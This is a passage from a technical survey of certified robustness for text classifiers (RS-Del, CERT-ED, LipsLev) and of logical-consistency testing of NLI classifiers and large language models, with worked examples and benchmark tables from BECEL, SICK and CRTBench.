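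Word certificates also cover character edits, because any number of typing errors inside one word counts as one replaced word. An edit that involves a space counts as at most two word edits. For example, splitting "downbeat" into "down beat" replaces one word and adds another. A radius of two words therefore covers every single-character edit, and a radius of six words covers any three such edits. The six-word radius also covers misspellings of any six words, however bad, as long as the spaces don't change.

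On AG News with 80% deletion, the median radius is 2, so at least half of the news items are certified against any one-character edit. At most 6.7% of the items are misclassified, so at least 43% are both correctly classified and certified against such an edit.

### Limiting the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took a different route with a method called LipsLev, which involves no chance and runs the classifier only once per text. It is based on the Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function can change. Let $g(S)$ be the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. If one edit can never change the margin by more than $G$, then $k$ edits can't change it by more than $kG$:

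$$|g(S) - g(S')| \le G \cdot d(S, S').$$

A margin of $g(S)$ therefore survives $\lfloor g(S)/G \rfloor$ edits. (If the division comes out even, the last edit could produce a tie.)

To find $G$, LipsLev limits the effect of an edit on each layer in turn. The network is a simple one. It turns every character into a vector, slides a window over the text and computes new vectors from the characters in the window, sets negative numbers to zero, adds up the results for all positions, and finally computes a score for each label. The limits are as follows:

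- *Character vectors.* Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and a replacement exchanges one vector for another. The largest possible change is either the length of the longest vector or the largest difference between any two.
- *Window.* Every character appears in several windows, once in each place. The limit is the sum of the largest effects that a character can have from each place.
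- *Zeroing and adding up.* Neither step can make a difference between two texts larger, so both count as 1.
- *Scores.* The limit is the size of the difference between the weights of the two labels.

Multiplying these limits gives $G$. The calculation needs a distance between sequences of vectors, because the later layers no longer contain characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an extension of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one adds the size of the change.

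For example, suppose an edit can change the character vectors by at most 1.0, and a window of two characters passes on at most 0.5 from one place and 0.3 from the other, for a total of 0.8. A news item scores 4.1 for sport, 1.3 for world news and 0.1 for business. The last limit is 2.0 for sport against business and 1.0 for sport against world news.

| Rival label | Margin | Largest change per edit | Margin divided by change | Edits survived |
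|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1.0 × 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| World news | 2.8 | 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 3.5 | 3 |

The certified radius is 2, the smaller of the two. Business is the greater threat despite its lower score, because each edit can close more of the gap.

On the film reviews of SST-2, a network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 87.2% but a verified accuracy of zero. Its $G$ was about 129, so certifying a single edit would have required a margin of about 129. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of every layer by that layer's limit during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. This raised verified accuracy at distance 1 to 7.2%, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell to 66.6%.

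They also tried penalizing a large $G$ during training instead. The strongest penalty produced a verified accuracy of 55.7%, by far the highest in that experiment, but only because the network had learned to give nearly every review the same label.

### What LipsLev can prove

For each dataset, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three versions of the network, each with a different measure of vector size. The table shows the version with the highest verified accuracy at distance 1. All figures are percentages. The fake-news results come from only 50 articles.

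| Texts | Clean accuracy | Distance 1, every string tried | Distance 1, LipsLev | Distance 2, Charmer's attack | Distance 2, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

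At distance 1, LipsLev misses many robust texts. On AG News it certifies 38.80% of the texts, although the network withstands every possible one-character edit on 62.07%. LipsLev can miss robust texts because each layer's limit assumes the worst possible edit, and a single edit may not be the worst for every layer. At distance 2, the network's robust accuracy on AG News lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. The lower figure is hard to call useful, since a classifier that always answered "sport" would have a verified accuracy of about 25% on these four topics at any distance.

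The fake-news results are much better. On 1,000 articles, one version of the network had a verified accuracy of 88.9% at distance 1, 38.5% at distance 4 and 4.3% at distance 10. Longer texts are generally easier to certify. Certified AG News items averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for uncertified ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The network's design probably helps too, because it adds up evidence over the whole text while the effect of each edit stays limited.

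LipsLev's great advantage is speed. The paper says it is four orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches on AG News. By the paper's timings, it is about 3,000 times faster than trying every string for the network in the table (0.0097 seconds instead of 29), and about 11,000 times faster for the other two versions. The paper claims a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude across all datasets, but its timings show speedups of roughly 900 to 165,000 times, which is closer to three to five orders of magnitude.

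The main earlier method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for every number inside the network. When adapted to insertions and deletions, it works only at distance 1. It verified 61.50% of IMDB reviews at that distance, almost twice as many as LipsLev, but took slightly longer than trying every string, which gives the exact answer. There is therefore little reason to use it for this purpose.

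### LipsLev and random deletion

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del on the networks from the table, deleting 90% of the characters. This comparison uses the same texts, units and distances for both methods. On AG News, RS-Del verified only 4.60% of the texts at distance 1, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev, and accuracy on unedited texts fell to 48.20%. On SST-2, RS-Del verified slightly more than LipsLev, 21.10% compared with 18.69%. RS-Del took one to two seconds per text on most datasets.

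This comparison puts random deletion at a disadvantage because it used the networks trained for LipsLev, whereas Huang and colleagues fine-tune their classifier on texts with deletions before using it. Deleting characters also destroys more information than deleting words. The minimum of 43% derived above for CERT-ED, which is also for AG News and a distance of one character, is higher than LipsLev's 38.80%. CERT-ED is also much more accurate on unedited items, at 93% compared with 75%. LipsLev was evaluated on the first 1,000 test items and CERT-ED on all 7,600, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 18 points. However, CERT-ED needs thousands of runs of a much larger network per text, and its certificates hold only with 95% confidence.

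For most uses, accuracy matters more than speed. A developer who wants certificates for a news-topic classifier would have to accept about one wrong answer in four with LipsLev, even on text that no one has attacked.

### When the same label is wrong

Both methods prove that the classifier's label stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct label also stays the same. This is a serious problem with word edits. "The film is good" and "The film is bad" differ by one word, so a classifier with a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence must give the second the same label. Changing a single character can also reverse a sentence's meaning, though much less often. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the correct answer in some tasks, such as sentiment analysis. A small radius may therefore be appropriate for a short film review, while a large radius is more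 likely to be desirable for a long spam email.

### Transformers and large language models

Nearly all current classifiers are transformers, and LipsLev doesn't work for them. It also works poorly for deeper versions of its own network, whose clean and verified accuracy both fell as Abad Rocamora and colleagues added layers. They name three obstacles to extending it to transformers. Transformers usually read subword tokens, and no one has bounded how much a one-character edit can change those tokens. The attention layers, which let each token draw on all the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the effect of an edit has no upper limit. Transformers that read single characters do poorly on tasks such as classifying film reviews. Researchers have modified image transformers to get around the attention problem, but those methods don't carry over easily to edit distance.

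Recent overviews still present LipsLev as the main example for text. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains LipsLev in its section on language models, and the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls it "a first step". No equivalent method for transformers seems to have been published yet.

Random deletion has no such restriction. Its proof uses only the classifier's votes, so it applies to transformers such as RoBERTa and could also apply to a large language model behind a paid service. That would be expensive, because the settings of Huang and colleagues would require thousands of calls to certify one text. The model would also have to classify texts that are missing most of their words, and developers can't always fine-tune it for that. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models, but only against replaced words, not inserted or deleted ones.

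## Logical consistency tests and the errors of fine-tuned classifiers

A certificate covers only texts that should all get the same label. Logical rules also link texts whose labels should differ, such as a statement and its negation. Researchers tested fine-tuned classifiers against such rules mainly between 2019 and 2022. Those models are several generations old, but later studies have found some of the same errors.

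### The rules

Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true. "Rex is a dog" contradicts "Rex is a cat", and vice versa. By the symmetry rule, a classifier that predicts contradiction for a premise and a hypothesis must predict it again when the two are swapped.

Neither entailment nor neutral is a symmetric label. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but the reversed pair is neutral because Rex may be a beagle. A test that swaps such pairs and requires the label to stay the same would count correct answers as errors. Jang and colleagues allow one exception, when the premise is more specific than the hypothesis. The hypothesis then can't entail the premise, so a pair without entailment still has none after the swap. They found that this holds throughout RTE, the small NLI dataset.

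Entailment needs a chain of three sentences instead. These are the four rules of Li and colleagues for a chain of P, H and Z:

| If the classifier predicts | it must also predict | Example (P, H, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails Z | P entails Z | Rex is a poodle, Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal |
| P entails H, H contradicts Z | P contradicts Z | Rex is a poodle, Rex is a dog, Rex is a cat |
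| P is neutral to H, H entails Z | P does not contradict Z | Rex is brown, Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal |
| P is neutral to H, H contradicts Z | P does not entail Z | Rex is brown, Rex is a dog, Rex is a cat |

The last two rules are less obvious. If "Rex is brown" entailed "Rex is a cat", it would rule out "Rex is a dog", and the first pair wouldn't be neutral.

A premise that entails a hypothesis contradicts the hypothesis's negation, because negation reverses a truth value. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog" and contradicts "Rex is not a dog". A neutral label stays neutral under negation. "Rex is a dog" is neutral toward both "Rex is asleep" and "Rex is not asleep", since it doesn't settle whether Rex is asleep.

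Implication tests apply to classifiers that label single statements as true or false. To be consistent, a classifier that labels "Rex is a poodle" true must also label "Rex is a dog" true, so if it labels "Rex is a dog" false, it must label "Rex is a poodle" false. If it labels "Rex is a poodle" false, it can give "Rex is a dog" either label. Paraphrases imply each other, so "Rex is bigger than Max" and "Max is smaller than Rex" must get the same label.

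### Two violation rates

Li and colleagues write every rule as "if $L$, then $R$", where $L$ and $R$ are both about the classifier's answers. For a dataset $D$ of linked inputs $x$, they define two violation rates:

$$\rho = \frac{\#\{x : L(x) \text{ holds and } R(x) \text{ fails}\}}{|D|}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\#\{x : L(x) \text{ holds and } R(x) \text{ fails}\}}{\#\{x : L(x) \text{ holds}\}}.$$

The first measure is the share of all cases in which the classifier breaks the rule. The second is the same share, computed only over cases where the rule's condition holds. For the symmetry rule, the condition is that the classifier predicts contradiction for at least one of the two orders of the sentence pair.

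Suppose a tester gives a classifier 1,000 sentence pairs, each in both orders. It predicts contradiction for 100 of them in at least one order, and for 60 of these 100 it gives a different label in the other order. These 60 pairs are 6% of all the pairs and 60% of those for which the classifier predicted contradiction at least once.

The 6% looks harmless, but only because the other 900 pairs can't break the rule. The two rates differ by exactly this factor:

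$$\rho = \tau \times \text{share of cases where the condition holds}.$$

A classifier can therefore lower the first rate by predicting contradiction less often. If it never predicts contradiction, the first rate is zero and the second is undefined. The first rate can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose another classifier predicts contradiction for 400 of the 1,000 pairs and fails on 80 of them. Its rates are 8% and 20%, so it does worse on the first rate although its contradiction predictions are far more reliable. The first rate is still worth reporting because it measures how often users would encounter a violation on texts like these.

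A true label also fits this scheme, as a rule whose condition always holds. Both rates then equal the ordinary error rate.

### Symmetry and transitivity in BERT

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI collections. It correctly labelled 90.1% of the test pairs in SNLI and 83.5% in MNLI. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. They drew 100,000 random groups of three unlabelled photo captions on the same topic. The symmetry test used two captions from each group, and the transitivity test used all three.

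The table gives violation rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and share of the training data used | Symmetry, all cases | Symmetry, condition holds | Transitivity, all cases | Transitivity, condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1% | 38.6 | 71.7 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| BERT, 5% | 25.3 | 62.4 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| BERT, 100% | 18.1 | 59.6 | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| LSTM, 5% | 25.8 | 69.5 | 9.9 | 21.0 |
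| LSTM, 100% | 16.8 | 53.6 | 5.3 | 16.0 |

Li and colleagues describe the 59.6% as the chance that BERT, having predicted contradiction for one order, is inconsistent on the other. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the figure is calculated over pairs with a predicted contradiction in *either* order. In one run for which they published full counts, BERT predicted contradiction for 18,679 pairs in the original order and for 10,712 of those after the swap. The prediction therefore changed for 43% of them, which is still a very high rate for such a simple rule.

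In 1,508 of the failures, the answer changed from contradiction to entailment. No interpretation of the sentences makes both answers correct. If A contradicts B and B entails A, then B can never be true, which is hardly the case for a photo caption.

Most pairs of random captions should be neutral, but BERT predicted entailment or contradiction for about 40% of them. Many of these predictions were presumably wrong, so the violation rate is probably lower on ordinary NLI pairs.

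The LSTM was about as consistent as BERT. When trained on all the data, it broke the symmetry rule slightly less often and the transitivity rules slightly more often. BERT's much better representation of language evidently didn't make it more consistent.

More labelled data reduced BERT's symmetry errors but not its transitivity errors. Li and colleagues conclude that labels don't teach a model to be consistent. The LSTM fits this conclusion less well, since its transitivity errors fell by almost half over all cases when it had all the data instead of 5%. (They also turned the rules into training losses, which reduced the errors much further.)

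The overall transitivity rate is about 15%, but the rate differs greatly between the four rules. The next table shows the differences for one BERT model. The last column is a baseline calculated from the same data. It is the violation rate expected if the label for P and Z were independent of the other two labels and BERT still used each label as often as it did.

| Rule | All cases (%) | Condition holds (%) | Unrelated labels (%) |
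|---|---|---|---|
| Entails, entails: must entail | 0.7 | 16.0 | 79 |
| Entails, contradicts: must contradict | 1.8 | 49.6 | 81 |
| Neutral, entails: must not contradict | 1.2 | 9.0 | 19 |
| Neutral, contradicts: must not entail | 1.0 | 9.3 | 21 |

BERT did fairly well on chains of entailment but failed half the time when the chain ended in a contradiction. The two rules that start with a neutral pair lower the overall failure rate. They apply more often than the others and are easy to satisfy, because each excludes only one of the three labels.

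Models also fail at transitivity outside NLI. *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) tests models on causes and effects in short descriptions of natural processes. For example, if clouds reduce sunshine and less sunshine means less photosynthesis, then clouds reduce photosynthesis. BERT answered 73.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.3% for people. BERT's answers about indirect effects also agreed with its answers about the separate steps much less often than people's did.

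### Swapping sentences with unfamiliar words

Ordinary NLI data can't show whether a classifier recognises an entailment in reverse, because the label "neutral" covers both unrelated sentences and pairs where only the second sentence entails the first. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) avoids this problem by using seven labels, with separate ones for forward and reverse entailment. Reversing the order of the sentences swaps these two labels and leaves the other five unchanged, so every pair has a known correct label in both orders.

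They wanted to find out whether networks are systematic, that is, whether a word contributes the same meaning to every sentence it appears in. People who know that "All pigs sleep" conflicts with "Some pigs don't sleep" also recognise a conflict between "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug", even without knowing what a blicket is, because "all", "some" and "don't" keep their usual meanings.

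The experiment used a small artificial language with quantifiers, nouns, verbs, modifiers and negation. Goodwin and colleagues trained four networks on 51,743 pairs of sentences. On held-out pairs with familiar words, the networks were 93% to 96% accurate. The researchers then tested the networks on pairs that combined the familiar function words with new nouns and verbs. For each test pair that a network labelled correctly, they checked whether it also labelled the swapped pair correctly.

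For six of the seven relations, the networks were right on 87% to 100% of the swapped pairs. For the seventh, exact opposites like the two sentences about blickets, they were right on only 57% to 67%. With nine times as much training data, the range was 66% to 84%.

The results for opposites also varied between sets of new words, with a standard deviation of 31 to 38 points in the smaller experiment. The sets differed only in the random vectors that stood for the new words, so the networks must have treated "all" or "don't" differently depending on the nouns and verbs nearby. Another of the paper's tests supports this. When a modifier was deleted from certain pairs of opposites, one network made no errors if the modifier was in the first sentence, but had a 13% error rate if it was in the second.

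This is good evidence that a network can be about 95% accurate without having learned a general rule, but it is weak evidence about BERT and its successors. The four networks were recurrent or convolutional and were trained only on the artificial language, whereas BERT was trained on a huge variety of real sentences containing words such as "all" and "not". The seven relations also weren't equally common in the four networks' training data, which may explain some of the difference between opposites and the other relations.

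### BECEL

In 2022, Jang and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks with BECEL, a benchmark of seven datasets. They ran it on small and large versions of seven pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. BECEL covers paraphrases, negation, symmetry, transitivity and what they call additive consistency. Additive consistency means that if a classifier gives two texts the same label, it also gives that label to the two texts joined together.

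The smaller BERT's results depend heavily on the task. All figures are violation rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. A dash means the benchmark has no such test.

| Dataset and task | Paraphrase | Negation | Symmetry | Transitivity | Joined texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 20.5 | 87.2 | – | – | – |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 16.6 | 90.3 | 7.6 | – | – |
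| RTE, small NLI collection | 15.8 | 76.9 | 17.8 | – | – |
| SNLI, large NLI collection | 11.0 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 4.0 | – |
| WiC, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 7.1 | – | 8.9 | 46.8 | – |
| SST-2, film reviews | 5.2 | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| AG News, news topics | 2.8 | – | – | – | 1.6 |

Paraphrases caused the least trouble in film reviews and news items. Jang and colleagues suggest that the labels for these texts depend on a few key words, such as names, which a paraphrase usually keeps.

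Negation caused by far the most errors. When one of two MRPC sentences with the same meaning was changed to mean the opposite, BERT's answer stayed the same nine times out of ten, presumably because the sentences still shared most of their words. Most models also assigned about the same confidence to these inconsistent answers as to consistent ones, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have caught them.

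The better results on SNLI probably don't show that classifiers handle negation consistently. The test negates the hypothesis only in entailment pairs, which should change the correct label to "contradiction". About 68% of SNLI training pairs with a negated hypothesis already have that label, so a classifier can pass by learning to answer "contradiction" when it sees "not".

Jang and colleagues conclude that such cues matter more than the design of the model. On negation, BERT did 74 points better on SNLI than on MRPC, whereas the best comparable model on MRPC beat BERT there by only 11 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because SNLI and MRPC also differ in their task and amount of training data. T5, whose multi-task training included SNLI, had the lowest violation rates for negation outside SNLI, which fits their explanation.

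The symmetry results confirm Li and colleagues' finding that classifiers break this rule, but at much lower rates than theirs. On SNLI pairs with a true label of contradiction, the 14 models changed their answer after the swap in 6% to 23% of cases. BERT's rate was 12% here and 60% on the photo captions, for at least two reasons. Jang and colleagues started from true contradictions, while many of the contradictions BERT predicted for random captions were probably mistakes. Jang and colleagues also calculated their rate over every pair in the test, including those for which the model never predicted contradiction.

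Symmetry errors also occur in newer systems. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) prompted LLMs with sentences about mathematics and found these errors in about one in ten contradictions.

The models did well on the transitivity test on SNLI but very badly on WiC. If a word has the same sense in sentences A and B, and the same sense in B and C, it must have the same sense in A and C. After labelling the first two pairs correctly, all 14 models still got 45% to 53% of the third pairs wrong, about the same as guessing at random between WiC's two labels.

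WiC has about 6,000 training examples and SNLI about 500,000, so the higher violation rates on WiC could be due to its smaller training set. To test this, Jang and colleagues retrained the two versions of Electra, another relative of BERT, on only 6,000 examples from SNLI. The violation rate rose from 3.3% to 10.0% for the smaller version and from 2.5% to 3.3% for the larger one. Both rates remained far below those on WiC, so the task itself must matter more than the amount of training data.

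More data reduced transitivity errors for the smaller Electra, whereas Li and colleagues found no such effect for BERT. The two studies measured different things. In BECEL, a chain counts only if the model labels the first two pairs correctly, and any wrong label for the third pair is a violation. A drop in accuracy therefore directly raises the violation rate, and the smaller Electra's accuracy fell from 92% to 65%.

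SNLI pairs often share a premise but not a hypothesis, so Jang and colleagues had to rearrange the rules for the SNLI chains. One rearranged rule, that if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z, is invalid. "Anna is in Paris" entails "Anna is in France" and contradicts "Anna is in Lyon", but being in France doesn't contradict being in Lyon. Jang and colleagues noticed that the rules failed for some chains and kept only those where at least two of three human judges agreed with the result. The test on these chains therefore relies on the judges and not on logic alone.

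Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In many of the tests, the difference between the two sizes of a model wasn't statistically significant, and in some the smaller one did better.

### Inconsistent annotators

People break the symmetry rule too, at least as a group. SICK is an NLI dataset of 9,840 sentence pairs based on picture captions, and crowd workers labelled each pair in both directions. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017) found 611 pairs labelled contradiction in only one direction; in the other direction, 603 were labelled neutral and eight entailment. Another 1,424 pairs were labelled contradiction in both directions. By Li and colleagues' definitions, the human labels violate the rule in 6% of all pairs and in 30% of those labelled contradiction in at least one direction.

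The reasons for the asymmetries in human labels suggest that it is fair to expect more consistency from a classifier, even one that learns from those labels. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva attribute most of the asymmetries to indefinite articles. In one pair, a fearful little boy is on a climbing wall in the first sentence, and "a fearful little boy" is on the ground in the second. The sentences contradict each other if this is the same boy, but are neutral if there are two boys. The annotators had no instructions on which to assume.

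Both readings are symmetric. The labels became asymmetric because different annotators used different readings, and each annotator labelled a given pair in only one direction. The 30% therefore measures disagreement between annotators, not self-contradiction. A single classifier labels both directions, so it contradicts itself when its answers are asymmetric. It may have learned a mixture of readings from its training labels, but this would explain its errors without making them correct.

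There is little direct evidence about individuals, but it suggests that they are consistent. Jang and colleagues gave five people 30 questions each from MRPC and found a symmetry violation rate of 0.7%, or one changed answer in 150. That test was small and covered a different rule, since MRPC is about whether sentences mean the same thing, not whether they contradict each other. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also reports from earlier experiments that annotators often have opposing perspectives but that each follows their own coherently.

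The objection is stronger against transitivity, because many NLI datasets don't use "entails" in the strict logical sense. According to a widely used definition, one text entails another if a typical reader would infer that the other is most likely true. On this definition, "Tweety is a penguin" entails "Tweety is a bird", and "Tweety is a bird" entails "Tweety can fly", but the first sentence doesn't entail the last. A classifier breaks the transitivity rule if it labels all three pairs as most readers would, so some violations may be sensible answers. Symmetry still holds under a similarly loose definition of contradiction. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva accept two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time, and this doesn't depend on their order.

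Asymmetry is only one source of disagreement about labels. *NeuralLog* (2021) points out that SICK labels folding a tortilla and unfolding a tortilla as neutral, but playing a guitar and not playing a guitar as a contradiction, although both pairs depend on whether the sentences describe the same man. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a corrected part of the dataset in which 409 of 3,016 labels differ from the original. Experts don't resolve the disagreement either. A later check of about 400 pairs where the corrections and the original disagreed found problems with roughly 100. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues argue that no guidelines can remove all such disagreement. For example, a woman cutting a tomato need not, strictly speaking, be slicing it, but most people would say she is.

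Wrong or debatable labels distort accuracy and BECEL's transitivity rate, which treats the true label as the correct answer. They don't directly affect the violation rates of Li and colleagues, which don't use true labels.

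## Logical consistency of large language models

To test the logical consistency of a prompted model, a tester sends each version of a question as a separate request, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The prompt allows only a few answers, such as "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". Testers usually set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. A program then extracts the answers and compares them.

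The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the studies below are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which already have successors.

### Five versions of one question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families, each with a base question and four rewritten versions. In one family, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining.

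| Version | Correct answer | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | "Is the ground wet?" |
| Contrapositive | Yes | The first premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" |
| Double negation | Yes | "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" |
| Negation flip | No | "Is the ground not wet?" |
| Passive voice | Yes | "Is the ground made wet?" |

Some families replace one of these versions with one that rewrites "all" and "some" or applies one of De Morgan's laws, for example by changing "at least one not" to "not both". Gu and Chen used templates to generate 50 families for each of seven kinds of reasoning, then checked them by hand, without independent annotators.

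The study tested five models in April 2026, two of them both without reasoning and with high reasoning effort, a setting in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Base accuracy is the share of base questions answered correctly. Family consistency is the share of families in which all five answers are correct. The last four columns show the pass rate for each kind of rewriting. All figures are percentages.

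| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
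| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly every base question correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of families. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, did so in 96.9%.

GPT-5.4-mini made the most errors on contrapositives, followed by double negations, and almost none on the passive voice. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not changes of wording, cause the inconsistency. This fits OpenAI's models better than Gemini or Claude. Gemini did slightly worse on the passive voice than on contrapositives, and Claude did only slightly better. De Morgan's laws are also logical changes, but they caused no errors in any model except Claude, which passed 96% of the time.

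The name "contrapositive" is also loose. In a family that asks whether cats are mammals, the contrapositive version asks whether it would be incorrect to claim that cats are *not* mammals, which is an equivalent question but not a contrapositive.

### What the family score measures

One wrong answer in five is enough to fail a family, so family consistency depends heavily on accuracy. If a model's answers were 95% accurate and independent of one another, it would get all five right in only

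$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of families. GPT-5.4-mini's score is about what this calculation predicts. Adding up its failures gives roughly 165 wrong answers to 1,750 questions, an accuracy of just over 90%. Five independent answers with that accuracy would all be right in about 61% of families, almost exactly the reported 60.3%. The contrast between 98.9% and 60.3% arises because the rewritten questions are harder for this model than the base questions, and because the second figure requires five correct answers instead of one.

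A model contradicts itself when it answers the base question correctly and an equivalent question incorrectly, because the two answers can't both be right. GPT-5.4-mini did this in up to 38.6% of families, the difference between its two scores. A few of these cases may be errors rather than contradictions. In some families, the base question is whether an animal must be a dog because it is a mammal, and the "flipped" question is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The correct answer to both is no, so a wrong "yes" to the second wouldn't contradict a "no" to the first. But the model failed on the negation flip in only about 5% of families, so such cases can't explain much of the difference.

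The figures for single kinds of rewriting are closer to a pure measure of consistency. They fit the share of families in which the base and rewritten answers are consistent with each other, whether or not they are correct. Gu and Chen's appendix defines them as the share in which both answers are correct, but they can't have been calculated that way. Claude Sonnet 4 has 96.9% for the negation flip, which all 350 families include, although it answered only 95.1% of base questions correctly.

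### Reasoning effort

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both without reasoning and with high effort, failing 47 families each time, but the failures were mostly of different types. Without reasoning, 25 of the 47 involved stacked negations, while with high effort, 40 involved quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). High effort raised its consistency from 50% to 94% on stacked negations and from 84% to 98% on fallacies about "if", but lowered it from 92% to 20% on quantifiers.

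With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions. All 119 answers were wrong according to the labels, and they were its only errors on these questions. Without reasoning, it gave this answer five times. Gu and Chen attribute the increase to excessive caution.

Another possible cause is an old dispute in logic over whether "All unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns. In everyday speech it does, because people assume that the group they are talking about exists. Modern formal logic does not require this, so if there are no unicorns, the first sentence is true and the second is false. If the labels assume that every group has members, a model that uses the formal reading will give the defensible answer "cannot be determined". Gu and Chen do not print any questions from the quantifier category, so it is unclear how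 many of the 119 answers are defensible.

This could excuse some of the errors, but it wouldn't make GPT-5.4 consistent. The wrong answers were spread unevenly over the five versions:

| Version | "Cannot be determined", out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Base | 24 |
| Double negation | 38 |
| Rewriting of "all" and "some" | 26 |
| Negation flip | 26 |
| Contrapositive (the remainder) | 5 |

In at least 24 − 5 = 19 families, the model classified the base question as undecidable but answered its contrapositive. In at least 38 − 24 = 14 others, it answered the base question but not its double negation. So at least 33 of the 40 failed families contain a contradiction whatever the correct labels are, provided the rewritten questions are equivalent. Even if the other seven were consistent, GPT-5.4's overall consistency with high effort would be at most about 89%. The finding that more reasoning barely changed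 its overall consistency therefore doesn't depend on the labels.

The measured benefit of high effort depends on the mix of questions. Without the quantifier families, high effort raised family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%. Quantifiers make up a seventh of CRTBench, and a benchmark with fewer of them would have shown a clear benefit.

Prompting a model to think step by step had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4's didn't change.

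### Negated questions

A wrong answer to a negated question isn't always a failure of logic, because English speakers often use such questions to ask for agreement. "Is it not the case that the ground is wet?" can mean "The ground is wet, isn't it?" If CRTBench's double negation is read this way, it asks the listener to agree that the ground is *not* wet, and the correct answer is no. The capital letters in "NOT" make this reading less likely but don't rule it out.

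Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that the ambiguity can have a huge effect. They asked 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". A typical question states that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that he might be there.

Some negated questions began with "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", which have only one meaning. The models answered 52.3% of these correctly. When Hasan and colleagues changed "incorrect" to "not correct" and "invalid" to "not valid", accuracy fell to 33.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 78.1% to 20.8%.

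Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the "not" questions are ambiguous. Their figures suggest that this ambiguity explains nearly all of the drop for the two Claude models. If "Is it not correct that" is read as a request for agreement, the correct answer to every question is reversed. Sonnet's accuracy then becomes 82.5% and Opus's 79.2%, both slightly higher than on the unambiguous questions. The models probably read the questions this way, as most people would.

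The study's main measure, the competence floor, deals with a different problem, a model's preference for one answer:

$$\text{floor} = \min(\text{Acc}_{\text{yes}}, \text{Acc}_{\text{no}}).$$

The two terms are the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and the accuracy on those whose correct answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 54.8% of questions correctly, but mainly because it nearly always said yes, and its floor was 0.095. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the largest Gemma 4 model had the highest, at 0.675. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, so these figures describe quick answers.

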